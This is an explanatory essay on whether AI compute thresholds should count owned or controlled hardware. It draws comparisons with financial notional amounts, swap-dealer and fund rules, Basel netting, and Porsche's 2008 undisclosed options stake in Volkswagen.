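# Should AI compute thresholds count the capacity a company controls or the hardware it owns?

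## What notional amount counts and what a compute threshold counts

A compute threshold is an amount of computing power at which a legal duty or restriction begins. Governments use these thresholds to regulate AI because the most capable models need very large numbers of specialised chips, and because chips and calculations are easier to measure than a model's abilities or dangers. The European Union uses a threshold to help decide which models are subject to extra testing and reporting requirements. The United States uses thresholds to decide which advanced chips need an export licence. Since November 2026, US thresholds have also set how much computing a foreign data centre may provide to Chinese companies before the supply of its chips needs a licence.

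A company that trains AI models may own its chips, rent them in another company's data centre, or hold a right to rent more later. If a threshold counts owned hardware, rented chips are attributed to their owner, which does not decide what they compute, rather than to the company renting them. Counting the capacity a company controls would include its rented chips, but may also include more capacity than it can use.

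Financial regulators face a similar choice with derivatives, contracts that let an investor gain or lose from an asset without owning it. Because an investor can pay little or nothing for a contract that refers to a very large holding, regulators often look at its notional amount, the quantity or face value of the underlying asset, regardless of what the contract cost or is now worth. How far this practice applies to computing depends on how closely a rented chip resembles a derivative.

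### Options, swaps and notional amount

An option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy (a call option) or sell (a put option) an asset at a fixed price on or before a set date. The option's buyer pays the seller a premium and can lose no more than that premium.

Suppose a share trades at $50 and an investor buys ten call contracts. Each contract gives the right to buy 100 shares at $52 within three months. Together the contracts cover 1,000 shares, so their notional amount is $50,000. At a premium of $2 a share, they cost $2,000.

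Delta measures how an option's value moves with the share price, which neither figure does. It is the amount by which the option's price changes when the share price changes by one dollar, and for a call it lies between 0 and 1. If delta is 0.4 and the share price rises by a dollar, the ten contracts gain about $400, the same as 400 shares worth $20,000 would gain. Multiplying the notional amount by delta gives that $20,000, which is called the delta-adjusted notional.

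Delta rises as the share price climbs towards the price at which the holder may buy, so a fund has to recalculate it each time it measures its exposure, as the law firm Perkins Coie points out in *Derivatives Exposure*. If the share in the example rose to $60 and delta to 0.9, the same ten contracts would move like $54,000 of shares, although the investor had bought nothing more.

A swap is an agreement to exchange streams of payments over a set period. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks and collects statistics on derivatives, gives a simple example in *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* (2025). A company has borrowed $10 million at a floating interest rate and fears that the rate will rise. It agrees to pay a counterparty a fixed rate and receive the floating rate in return. If the fixed rate is 4% and the floating rate rises to 5%,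 the counterparty owes the company a net $100,000 a year, which covers the extra interest on the loan. The notional amount is $10 million. The parties use it only to calculate the interest payments and never exchange it under the swap.

In other contracts, the notional amount is closer to what the parties actually pay. The parties to most currency derivatives exchange the full amount. In a credit default swap, which works like insurance against a borrower's default, the notional amount is what the seller may have to pay out.

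The market value of a contract is what it would cost to replace today. A swap normally starts at zero and gains value for one side as prices move, while the ten calls start at the $2,000 premium. For the market as a whole the two measures lie far apart. In *OTC derivatives statistics at end-December 2014*, the Bank for International Settlements put the notional amount of privately traded derivatives at $630 trillion, and called gross market value a "more meaningful measure of amounts at risk". (Gross market value sums replacement costs before netting, the setting-off of contracts between the same two parties, as Gruić, Son and von Peter (2025) explain in *Introduction to the BIS derivatives statistics*.)

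However, supervisors who looked only at market values would miss the payment that a currency swap or a credit default swap may require. Balance sheets show the swap's market value but not this payment, and *International finance through the lens of BIS statistics* warns that the payment can be much larger than the market value.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses notional amount to help decide which investment funds must run a risk-management programme for their derivatives. Its rule 18f-4, which it explained in the Federal Register in *Use of Derivatives by Registered Investment Companies and Business Development Companies* (2020), exempts funds whose derivatives exposure stays within 10% of net assets. Exposure is the sum of notional amounts, and a fund may adjust its options for delta.

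The delta adjustment can determine whether a fund is exempt from the programme. A fund with net assets of $300,000 that sold the ten calls in the earlier example would have an exposure of 16.7% of net assets at full notional amount, so the programme would apply. After the adjustment, its exposure would be 6.7% and it would be exempt. The SEC acknowledged that gross notional amount could be called "relatively blunt", but it wanted an efficient way to identify funds that make little use of derivatives, not a measure of risk.

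### Operations, speed and total processing performance

Most of what AI chips do is multiply and add decimal numbers. Each multiplication or addition is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a chip's speed is the number it performs per second, written FLOP/s. FLOP measures an amount of computation and FLOP/s measures a rate, like kilometres and kilometres per hour. In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s and performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs at that speed for a week.

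US export controls use a different rating, total processing performance or TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls (and shares the initials BIS with the bank in Basel), set out the formula in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. The industry counts this as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. Manufacturers' published speeds already include this doubling. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. Chips process short numbers faster than long ones, so multiplying by bit length keeps a chip's rating from rising merely because its maker quotes the speed for short numbers. If the product still differs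 between bit lengths, the highest value applies.

For Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip, the sum goes as follows. The datasheet from NVIDIA gives 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and 3,958 trillion for 8-bit numbers. Both figures assume sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and without it they halve, as Tübingen ML Cloud's page *H100* notes. The export rule takes the lower, "dense" figures:

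- at 16 bits, 989.5 × 16 = 15,832
- at 8 bits, 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

An H100 therefore has a TPP of about 15,800. The 2023 rule placed any data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in its strictest category. The A100, at 312 × 16 = 4,992, was just above that threshold. TPP is still the official rating. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved exports to China and Macau to case-by-case review for certain chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H100 is below both limits.

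### Capacity held and operations used

There are two kinds of compute threshold, which are easy to confuse because the word "compute" is used for both. One kind applies to the operations a developer used to train a particular model, measured in FLOP. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

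The other kind of threshold applies to capacity, regardless of how it is used, and is measured as a speed or a rating such as TPP. The 2023 order also had a threshold of this kind, which required reporting of computing clusters above a certain speed. Heim and Koessler distinguish it from training thresholds because it concerned "the mere possession of computing infrastructure", which a company can use to run models as well as to train them.

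*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a current example, the US rule of November 2026. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies that are based, or have a parent based, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. It takes 758 H100s to exceed that threshold.

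Capacity thresholds and training thresholds are related by time. At 16 bits, 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to 7.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Chips with that combined rating would need about 154 days at full rated speed to perform 10²⁵ operations, and more than four years to perform 10²⁶. Real workloads run below rated speed, so they take longer. A capacity threshold limits how much computation a company can do in a given period, while a training threshold counts the operations it used, or plans to use, for one model.

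The choice between counting owned and controlled compute matters much more for capacity thresholds than for training-run thresholds. A training run of 10²⁵ operations is the same size on rented chips as on owned ones, and the model's developer is responsible for all of it. But to measure a company's capacity, somebody has to decide whether rented chips count toward their owner or the customer renting them.

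### Four measures of a company's compute

A regulator could assign capacity to companies in four ways. Imagine a developer that owns 1,000 H100s and has leased 400 of them to other firms. It rents 2,000 more, split between two distant sites, and has a right to take another 3,000 next year.

| Measure | What it counts | Nearest thing in finance | The imagined developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owned compute | Rated performance of chips to which the company holds title, whoever uses them | Shares held outright | 1,000 chips, 15.8 million TPP |
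| Controlled compute, at rated performance | Rated performance of chips whose workload the company can decide, whether it owns, leases or reserves them | Notional amount | 2,600 chips, 41.2 million TPP |
| Controlled compute, adjusted | The same, scaled to what the company could do with it | Delta-adjusted notional | Depends on the links between sites, the lease terms and the weight given to the right to expand |
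| Compute actually used | Operations performed over a period | None | Whatever the meters record, in FLOP |

In this example, the developer controls more than two and a half times as much compute as it owns. The 3,000 chips under option belong in neither figure, because the developer cannot yet decide what they do. A regulator who counted them in full would get 5,600 chips and 88.7 million TPP.

The table omits market value because it has almost no bearing on computing capacity. A tenant that leases chips at the going rent has full use of them, but the lease's market value is zero, like that of a swap on its first day, because the tenant could replace it at no loss.

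### How far the comparison with options holds

Among derivatives, an ordinary lease of compute is closer to a total return swap than to an option, although leases and options both give access to something large for a smaller payment. The tenant can use the chips now, without exercising a further right or waiting for a price to move. In a total return swap, one party receives whatever an asset earns or gains in price, and in return pays a financing charge and any losses. The SEC observed in its Federal Register release that such a swap gives substantially the same exposure as borrowing money to buy the asset. Its delta is in effect 1, so its value moves about one for one with the asset's price. The discount regulators apply to options therefore does not by itself justify discounting a lease. A discount would need a reason specific to computing, such as chips in different locations being unable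 to work together.

A right to expand is a true option, and the fee for reserving the capacity corresponds to the premium. But the right has no usable delta. The delta of a share option comes from the market prices of the share and the option, whereas a developer's decision to take up 3,000 more chips depends on its plans and on whether the supplier has them ready. Even a good estimate could mislead, because a regulator that weighted the right at 0.4 would record 1,200 chips, while the developer might have none of them one day and all 3,000 the next. The SEC saw a milder form of this problem in funds. It allowed delta adjustment but warned that adjusted exposure can grow quickly when markets are under stress, which it gave as one reason for keeping its threshold at 10% instead of 20% or 25%.

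An owner that leases out chips keeps title to them but gives up their use to the tenant. In a derivative, one party's gain is the other's loss, so positions cancel across the market. Leases cancel too, in that when a tenant controls a chip, its owner does not. A register that credited the chip to both would count it twice. The same problem arises in derivatives statistics when two dealers report the same trade, and Gruić and colleagues describe how the Bank for International Settlements corrects its totals for this.

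Compute is in one respect easier to count than notional amounts, because the compute a company controls cannot exceed the chips that exist, unless a supplier promises the same chips to two customers at once. Notional amounts have no such limit, since two parties can always write another contract on the same share or interest rate.

Financial rules and compute rules are also concerned with opposite sides of a contract. The SEC's exposure test leaves out instruments that carry no future obligation to pay. An investor who has bought calls and paid the full premium owes nothing more, so the test counts the seller's position but not the investor's. In computing, the concern is usually the holder of the right, who will decide what the chips train or run. A compute rule copied too closely from rule 18f-4 would therefore count the cloud company that has promised capacity and miss the developer entitled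 to use it.

Options and compute differ most in what exposure means. An option's exposure is how many dollars it gains or loses for each dollar's move in the underlying asset. A developer's exposure, if the word fits, is what it could train or run. Price sensitivities add up, so 400 shares in one account and 400 in another gain exactly as much as 800 in a single account. But whether two clusters of 1,000 chips can train one model together depends on the network between them. The November 2026 rule deals with this by adding up capacity across linked data centres, which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities networked to share work as a unified whole.

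TPP also doesn't account for time. A thousand H100s rented for a weekend have the same rating as a thousand rented for five years. At rated speed, the weekend rental yields about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, while the five-year rental yields about 1.6 × 10²⁶, far above it. Finance has a precedent for adjusting for time. Rule 18f-4 lets a fund convert interest-rate contracts into the equivalent in ten-year bonds. In the example Perkins Coie quotes, a three-month contract with a notional amount of $1,000,000 counts as 3/120 of that, or $25,000. A similar weight for the length of a lease would probably improve a compute count more than imitating the delta adjustment used for options.

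### What the threshold is for

No single measure is best for every threshold, because regulators use thresholds for different purposes. If a regulator only wants to find the companies it should supervise, a rough measure is enough, as long as it misses few of them and false alarms do little harm. Such a filter may need little precision. In the SEC's figures, 79% of funds had adjusted notional amounts below 10% of net assets and 83% were below 25%, so moving the line from 10% to 25% would have changed the treatment of only 4% of funds. Heim and Koessler similarly want training thresholds to serve as an "initial filter" that brings a model to a regulator's attention, after which evaluations of the model should determine what safeguards it needs. For a filter on capacity, controlled compute at rated performance is the natural choice, because it includes developers that rent hardware and doesn't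 require regulators to judge how well developers use it.

Limiting capability is a harder task. If the law caps a company's computing, an overstated count takes away computing that the company could not have used for the forbidden purpose, and an understated count allows that purpose. Ownership is almost irrelevant to such a limit. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the November rule aims to prevent companies from getting round existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries. A limit on owned chips could not achieve that, since these customers own none of the chips they use. But a limit based on rated performance can still overstate or understate a company's usable capacity, so adjusting the count for time and for links between sites is worth the effort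 here.

A government that wants to allocate a scarce supply, for example by capping how many chips may go to each country or buyer, mainly needs to count each chip once and know where it is. Legal ownership and place of installation do this better than control, which can pass from one tenant to another within a month while the hardware stays in place. Owned compute is a weak guide to what a developer can do, but it may be the most practical of the four measures for dividing up shipments.

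## Swap markets: rules triggered by notional amount

At the end of 2025, the world's over-the-counter (OTC), or privately traded, derivatives had a notional amount of $844.6 trillion and a gross market value of $22.8 trillion, or 2.7% of the notional amount, according to the Bank for International Settlements. *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), by the derivatives industry's trade association, ISDA, compares these figures with gross credit exposure, which is what remains of market value after netting, where the law allows it. Gross credit exposure was $3.4 trillion, or 0.4% of the notional amount. Even that figure is on the high side, because it does not subtract collateral, the cash and securities that parties hand over to cover what they owe.

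Notional amount grew by 20.7% during 2025, and credit exposure by 13.2%. Some of the growth in notional amount came from changes in measurement. The Bank for International Settlements collects figures from a wider group of dealers every third year, including 2025. According to its *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* (2025), the additional dealers accounted for 11% of the notional total in June 2025, up from 9% in 2022. The dollar also fell, which raised the dollar value of contracts in euros and sterling.

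Much of the gap between notional amount and market value arises because the parties to interest-rate derivatives, which make up 79% of the total, never exchange the notional amount. The gap between market value and credit exposure comes from netting, which reduced credit exposure by 85.3%.

### How opposite trades add up

Suppose a bank agrees to pay a fixed 4% on $10 million for five years and to receive a floating rate. Later that day it enters a second swap on the same terms, except that it receives the 4% and pays the floating rate. The second swap doubles the notional amount of the bank's swaps to $20 million but removes the interest-rate risk. If the floating rate rises to 5%, the bank gains $100,000 a year on the first swap and loses $100,000 a year on the second. If the rate falls to 3%, the bank loses $100,000 a year on the first and gains $100,000 a year on the second.

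The bank has also removed the credit risk if both swaps are with the same dealer, under a contract that lets the two parties settle only the difference, because neither then owes the other anything. If the swaps are with different dealers and the one that owes the bank $100,000 a year fails, the bank must still pay the other.

Clearing houses (central counterparties) make such offsets more common. A clearing house becomes the counterparty to both sides of a trade, so a bank that clears two opposite swaps there can set one against the other. But clearing also turns one trade between dealers into two contracts, and statistics that add up contracts may count it twice. ISDA puts the cleared share of interest-rate notional amount at 78.8% before adjusting for this double-counting and at least 64.9% afterward.

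Large banks hold many offsetting swaps. In *Do Banks Hedge Using Interest Rate Swaps?*, McPhail, Schnabl and Tuckman examined the individual swap positions of the 250 largest US banks and found an average notional amount of $434 billion per bank. Yet a one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would have reduced the value of the average bank's swaps by only 0.1% of its equity.

### Entity-netted notionals

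In 2018, Richard Haynes, John Roberts, Rajiv Sharma and Bruce Tuckman, economists at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed a measure that allows for these offsets, called entity-netted notionals (ENNs). The CFTC regulates most of the US swap market. The data company Clarus explains the three steps of the calculation in *Entity Netted Notionals*.

First, the economists convert every contract to a common maturity. A 30-year swap gains or loses far more than a two-year swap when rates move, because the difference in payments lasts longer. They therefore count each contract as the amount of five-year swap that is equally sensitive to rates. This can change the totals a great deal. For example, Clarus reports that in one week of February 2018, dealers traded $254 billion of ordinary dollar interest-rate swaps with each other and $211 billion of overnight index swaps, which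 have a floating side that follows an overnight rate and are often short. In five-year equivalents, the ordinary swaps came to $313 billion and the overnight index swaps to $11 billion.

Second, they net the contracts within each pair of counterparties, one currency at a time. A party that receives the fixed rate is "long" and a party that pays it is "short". In the study's example, a pension fund is long $300 million and short $200 million against a dealer, and an asset manager is long $400 million and short $500 million against the same dealer. The gross notional amount is $1.4 billion. After netting, the pension fund is long $100 million against the dealer, and the dealer is long $100 million against the asset manager.

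Third, they add up the net long positions, which gives $200 million. They count the dealer's position, even though the dealer only stands between the other two, because dealers in that position often hold contracts of different maturities on each side and so carry some risk themselves. Leaving the dealer out would give $100 million.

By 15 December 2017, US entities had reported swaps with a notional amount of $179 trillion. Converting that to five-year equivalents reduced it to $109 trillion, and netting reduced it further to $15 trillion, just over 8% of the original figure. In *Remarks of Chairman J. Christopher Giancarlo before Derivcon 2018*, Giancarlo (2018), then chairman of the CFTC, pointed out that by this measure the swap market was about as large as the $16 trillion market for US Treasury bonds. A later version of the study, *Risk Transfer with Interest Rate Swaps* (Baker, Haynes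 and colleagues, 2021), found a wider gap, between $231 trillion of notional amount and $13.9 trillion of ENNs.

Baker and colleagues also found that 92% of the entities using these swaps were only long or only short. These entities have no offsetting trades to net, so their notional amounts, once converted for maturity, are a fair guide to their interest-rate positions. Gross notional amount is most misleading for the small number of large firms that hold the offsetting trades.

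Calculating ENNs requires the identity of both parties to every trade. Public data leave this out, so in practice only regulators can do it. The CFTC went on to publish ENN reports roughly every quarter, but the latest on its list covers the third quarter of 2022. Giancarlo warned that ENNs do not measure credit risk, and said he had not commissioned them to replace the notional threshold for swap dealers.

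Netting matters much less for compute. Rented chips do not cancel each other out, so a developer that rents 1,000 from each of two cloud companies can use 2,000. The closest equivalent to a swap dealer is a reseller that leases chips and rents them out again, and a count of controlled compute already excludes chips that a company has passed on to others.

### The $8 billion line for swap dealers

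US law requires swap dealers, firms that make a business of entering into swaps, to register with the CFTC and follow its rules on risk management, record-keeping and the treatment of customers. Congress told the agency to exempt firms that deal only in small amounts, which the CFTC measures by notional amount. A firm is exempt if the swaps that it and its unregistered affiliates under common control have entered into as dealers over the past 12 months total no more than $8 billion in gross notional amount. The limit is $25 million for dealing with "special entities", a protected class of customer.

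In 2012 the CFTC set the general limit at $3 billion, with a temporary limit of $8 billion while it gathered data. It postponed the drop to $3 billion twice, then made the $8 billion limit permanent in *De Minimis Exception to the Swap Dealer Definition* (2018). The limit appears to be unchanged. The registration scheme is still running, and in March the CFTC (2026) asked for comments on extending its paperwork requirements.

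This test counts a firm's swap business over a year, regardless of its net risk. That helps regulators identify dealers, because a dealer that offsets every customer's swap with another may carry almost no interest-rate risk, yet thousands of customers may depend on it. The law aims to protect those customers as well as the financial system. The trading firm Virtu asked the CFTC to exempt market makers whose net open positions stayed within $1 billion. The CFTC did not adopt this exemption, which could have excluded firms that did a great deal of business.

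Supporters of notional amount also argued that it is hard to dispute. Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, told the CFTC that the measure is stable because it does not depend on market valuations, model forecasts or how bankruptcy courts would treat a contract. The group added that notional amount tracks operational risk, meaning potential losses from failures in a firm's own processes. A firm has to process two opposite swaps even if their values cancel. Giancarlo, who wanted people to stop using notional amount to describe the size of the market, agreed that it might remain the better guide to operational risk.

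The American Bankers Association objected that the threshold does not account for risk, and suggested using initial margin instead, the collateral that parties post at the start of a trade. The CFTC replied that firms had already built systems around the existing test, but it did not rule out adopting a risk-based measure later.

The CFTC also had evidence that where the threshold was set made little difference to most of the market. Its staff examined about $221 trillion of swaps from 2017, excluding those on physical commodities such as oil, and estimated how much of this activity would involve at least one likely dealer at different thresholds.

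| Registration line | Share of notional amount | Share of transactions | Share of counterparties that trade with a likely dealer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | 99.96% | 99.83% | 90.75% |
| $8 billion | 99.95% | 99.77% | 88.80% |
| $100 billion | 99.88% | 99.20% | 81.19% |

Raising the threshold to $100 billion would hardly have changed the amount of regulated swap activity, but 2,645 counterparties would no longer have had a trading partner likely to count as a dealer. The CFTC gave this as a reason not to raise it. Lowering the threshold to $3 billion would have brought in another 680 counterparties, which the CFTC considered too small a gain for the cost. The bank SVB had estimated that registration costs a firm $8 million to $10 million initially and $2 million a year afterwards, and many commenters expected smaller firms to stop dealing rather than pay.

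A crude measure works well here because a few very large firms are on one side of almost every swap. If advanced chips are similarly concentrated, a regulator could probably identify most of the companies it cares about from a rough count of controlled compute, wherever it set the threshold.

The test is less simple than its supporters suggest, because only dealing counts towards the $8 billion and trade reports do not record why a firm entered into a swap. To estimate who was dealing, the CFTC's staff removed types of firm that mostly invest or hedge and, of the remaining firms, kept only those with at least ten counterparties. That filter would miss 17% of registered dealers. Better Markets, another advocacy group, wanted the CFTC to count all of a firm's swaps, so that firms could not decide for themselves which ones were dealing. The CFTC answered that the statute covers only dealing.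 A rule on controlled compute would face a similar difficulty, because regulators can look up a chip's rating but would have to read contracts to establish who decides its workload.

Notional amount can be hard to calculate. For commodity swaps, the CFTC's staff needed prices, quantities, units, grades and locations, and the industry had no standard method for combining them, so the staff counted trades and counterparties instead. Energy companies' trade groups also pointed out that when commodity prices rise, the same amount of dealing has a higher notional amount. A firm could approach the $8 billion threshold because gas had become more expensive. Compute thresholds based on TPP avoid this problem because TPP does not depend on a chip's price.

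The SEC has its own notional thresholds for dealers in swaps based on securities. In May 2026 it was considering whether to lower them, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Mulls Lower Thresholds for Major Swap Dealer Regulations* (2026), but the current levels will stay until May 2028.

### The Basel approach: adjusting each trade

Bank supervisors need a finer measure when they decide how much capital a bank must hold in case its derivatives counterparties fail. If they used gross notional amount, the bank with two cancelling swaps would need twice as much capital as a bank with only one of them. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, instead adjusts the notional amount of every trade. The formula in the Basel Committee's *Standardised approach to counterparty credit risk* is:

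effective notional = adjusted notional × maturity factor × supervisory delta

For a currency contract, the adjusted notional is the foreign-currency amount converted into the bank's own currency. For an interest-rate swap, it also depends on how long the contract runs, for the same reason that ENNs use five-year equivalents. The maturity factor reflects the period over which the bank's exposure could grow, which is shorter if the counterparty regularly posts collateral. The supervisory delta is positive for long trades and negative for short ones. For options, it also reflects that their value does not move one for one with the underlying asset.

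The two opposite swaps in the example have the same adjusted notional and maturity factor, but their deltas have opposite signs. If both are with one dealer under an enforceable netting agreement, their effective notionals add up to zero. If they are with different dealers, the bank has to calculate its exposure to each dealer separately, so the swaps do not offset.

The bank then sorts its trades with each counterparty into "hedging sets", groups within which long and short positions may offset each other. It combines the effective notionals with supervisory factors, which represent how far interest rates, exchange rates or share prices might move, to get an add-on for each of five asset classes. The bank has to sum these add-ons with no allowance for the chance that gains in one class offset losses in another. The total, which the bank may scale down if it holds surplus collateral, is its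 potential future exposure. The bank adds the cost of replacing the trades today, after collateral, and multiplies the sum by 1.4.

The Committee published this method in 2014 to replace two older ones. It wanted a method that was more sensitive to risk and treated collateral better, as the Central Bank of the UAE's *Counterparty Credit Risk* explains. The improved method requires more work, much of it legal. Before a bank may net its trades with a counterparty, it needs written legal opinions that the courts would uphold the netting agreement. The opinions must cover the law of the counterparty's home country, the law of the country where any foreign branch involved is located, and the law that governs the contracts themselves. If any relevant supervisor doubts that the agreement is enforceable, neither party may use it to reduce its exposure.

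The method also relies on judgement. Banks must assign each trade to the asset class that drives most of its risk, and supervisors can require them to assign a complex trade to several. The Committee chose the supervisory factors and the correlations between assets. Banks therefore don't have to build a model and can't choose convenient assumptions, but any errors the Committee made affect every bank that uses the method. Banks can use their own models instead if their supervisor approves, which gives them more discretion and the supervisor more to check.

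An adjusted compute count would need similar decisions, such as how much weight to give a short lease or a slow link between sites. Companies would have less room to argue if the regulator set these weights itself.

### Rule 18f-4: a simple test first, then a model

The SEC's rule 18f-4 uses both notional amount and a risk model. A fund whose notional derivatives exposure exceeds 10% of its net assets generally has to limit its value at risk, a model's estimate of the loss that the fund is unlikely to exceed over a set period. The compliance-software company DFIN (2025) describes a relative and an absolute version of this limit. If the fund's derivatives risk manager considers a reference portfolio appropriate, the relative limit applies, and the fund's value at risk may not exceed 200% of that portfolio's. Otherwise, the absolute limit applies, and the fund's value at risk may not exceed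 20% of its net assets. The SEC thus accepts the cost and discretion of a model only for funds with enough derivatives to justify them.

Funds near the 10% threshold also have some discretion. A fund may choose to adjust options for delta, convert interest-rate contracts to ten-year equivalents, and leave out positions it has closed out, such as a pair of swaps that cancel each other. Perkins Coie expects funds that want the exemption to make these adjustments to lower their exposure.

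The adjustments also take work. Perkins Coie's *The Derivatives Exposure Equation* sets out the whole calculation as a single formula. The firm found little difficult mathematics in it apart from the calculation of delta. It expected compliance officers to have trouble with the number of variables and with the need to use adjusted notional amounts for some instruments and unadjusted amounts, principal or market values for others.

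Even the starting figure can be uncertain. When Perkins Coie tried to work out how to calculate "notional amount", it found that the SEC's release on the rule uses the term 63 times without directly explaining it. Mondaq's *Assessing the Limited Derivatives User Requirements of Rule 18f-4* shows why this matters with the example of a fund that borrows $10,000 of shares and sells them, hoping the price will fall. If the price rises by 1%, the fund's exposure under the rule becomes $10,100. If the fund had made the same bet through a total return swap with a notional amount of $10,000, its exposure would apparently have stayed at $10,000.

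Compute rules could have the same problem if they let companies choose their adjustments. A developer would claim a discount for a slow connection between two sites but would be unlikely to volunteer that it had since installed a faster one. If a rule adjusts the count at all, it should make both upward and downward adjustments compulsory.

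## Porsche and Volkswagen, 2008: options that disclosure rules did not count

Stock markets also have thresholds based on ownership. In Germany, investors must disclose their holding in a listed company when their voting rights reach 5%, 10% or any of several higher levels, so other investors can see who might gain control. In 2008 this rule covered shares, but many investors understood it to exclude options that paid out only in cash.

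On Sunday 26 October 2008, the sports-car maker Porsche SE disclosed in *Porsche heads for domination agreement* that it held 42.6% of the voting shares of Volkswagen, a much larger carmaker. It also held cash-settled options on another 31.5%, which brought the total to 74.1%. Until then, no official disclosure had shown the options.

### How Porsche built the position

The holder of a physically settled call option pays the agreed price and receives shares. With a cash-settled call, no shares change hands, and the seller pays the holder the amount by which the share price exceeds the agreed price. If the agreed price is €150 and the share trades at €200, the seller pays €50.

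*Market Efficiency and Limits to Arbitrage* (Allen, Haas and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs what Porsche did from documents in a Stuttgart criminal case. In July 2005, the families that controlled Porsche secretly authorised it to acquire 80% of Volkswagen's voting shares. The German state of Lower Saxony held the other 20%. Porsche then bought shares while also buying cash-settled calls and selling cash-settled puts. Most of the calls had a matching put with the same strike price (the fixed price in the option) and the same date.

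By buying a call and selling a put at the same strike price, Porsche could fix the price of a future purchase. Suppose the strike price is €150 and there are no premiums. If the share rises to €200, the call pays Porsche €50, so buying a share in the market costs it €150 overall. If the share falls to €100, the call is worthless and Porsche must pay €50 on the put, so a share again costs it €150 overall. Together, the options gain or lose one euro for each euro the share price rises or falls, like a total return swap.

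The disclosure thresholds applied to voting rights, and a cash-settled option gives its holder neither votes nor a claim to shares. Allen and colleagues describe the rules as unclear, but BaFin, the German financial regulator, investigated another case that year and decided that German law had not required disclosure of cash-settled derivatives. The car-parts maker Schaeffler had built up an undisclosed stake of almost 36% in its larger rival Continental, including 28% through such derivatives.

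Porsche's shares and options together exceeded 61% of Volkswagen's voting shares by 4 March 2008 and 72% by 27 July. Porsche said publicly in March that it wanted to raise its stake above 50%, and a week later it denied media reports that it was aiming for 75%.

### Where the shares went

Porsche bought its options from Maple Bank, the German subsidiary of a Canadian financial group. Maple would owe Porsche money if Volkswagen's share price rose, so it bought Volkswagen shares, whose gains would cover the payments. If the price fell, the puts would cover its losses on the shares.

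Maple would have crossed the disclosure threshold if it had held all these shares itself, so it passed them to other banks in exchange for options and futures that gave it the same protection. The other banks kept the shares as their own hedges. Allen and colleagues found that no financial institution had disclosed a holding above 4.9%. If the banks held shares against all of Porsche's 31.5%, there must have been at least seven of them.

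None of these banks controlled Volkswagen, but they could not sell their shares without exposing themselves to losses on the derivatives. Porsche's 42.6%, the 31.5% behind its options and Lower Saxony's 20.3% left only 5.6% of the voting shares free to trade. That was an upper estimate, because index funds also held Volkswagen shares. An investor who counted Porsche's shares but not its options would have expected 37.1% to be available.

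Many investors were betting that Volkswagen's share price would fall. They had sold short, meaning they had borrowed and sold shares and would later have to buy replacements for the lenders. These short positions came to about 13% of the voting shares, more than twice the number free to trade.

The shares had closed at about €210 on the Friday before Porsche's announcement. On Monday they opened at €350 and closed at €471 as short sellers tried to buy. On Tuesday the price passed €1,005, which briefly made Volkswagen the world's most valuable listed company. Allen and colleagues estimate that the short sellers lost more than €20 billion and that Porsche gained at least €6 billion.

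On Wednesday, Porsche SE said it would settle options on up to 5% of the shares to prevent further distortions (*Short Sellers Responsible for Extreme Price Movements in Volkswagen Ordinary Shares*, 2008). The settlement released shares that the banks had been holding as hedges. By Friday the price had fallen to about €475, and at the end of the year it was €250.

Porsche's announcement had also left out the puts it had sold. By late 2007, it had sold puts on more than 20% of Volkswagen's voting shares without holding matching calls, and these could only add to its losses if the price fell. In the week before the announcement, Volkswagen's voting shares fell by 41%. Allen and colleagues estimate that Porsche's options lost €15.7 billion in value that week, when the company's book equity was about €16.8 billion. Counting only the calls would have shown how many Volkswagen shares Porsche might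 acquire, but not how much money it could lose.

### How the court cases ended

Allen and colleagues argue that Porsche manipulated the market to save itself from insolvency, but the German courts did not find the company liable. In March 2016, a Stuttgart court acquitted Porsche's former chief executive, Wendelin Wiedeking, and former finance chief, Holger Härter, of manipulating the share price, as Fortune (2016) reported.

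Investors also sued for damages. According to Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH, 2023), they mainly argued that Porsche had first falsely denied wanting to take over Volkswagen and then, when the financial crisis had put a takeover out of reach, falsely announced one to profit from the jump in the share price.

In December 2016, Germany's Federal Court of Justice dismissed a claim by 19 hedge funds against Porsche for about €1.2 billion, according to IndustryWeek's *Porsche Holding Wins Hedge Fund Lawsuit at Germany's Top Court* (2016). A larger group of claims, worth about €5.4 billion, went to a higher regional court in Celle. In September 2022 that court found that Porsche's 2008 statements to the market were accurate, according to Porsche SE. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice rejected an appeal by about 40 plaintiffs, mostly US hedge funds. The decision is final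 and the plaintiffs will receive nothing, Borsa Italiana's *Porsche Holding* reports.

These cases were about whether Porsche had misled investors. It was up to legislators to decide whether disclosure law should count cash-settled options, and the EU had decided this long before the litigation ended.

### How the Transparency Directive counts options

The EU's Transparency Directive governs the disclosure of large holdings in listed companies. In 2013 the EU amended Article 13 to cover both instruments that give the holder a right to acquire existing voting shares and instruments with a similar economic effect that pay only in cash. Options, futures and swaps can fall into either group.

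The Directive counts the full notional number of shares if the holder can receive shares, and that number multiplied by delta if the contract can only be settled in cash.

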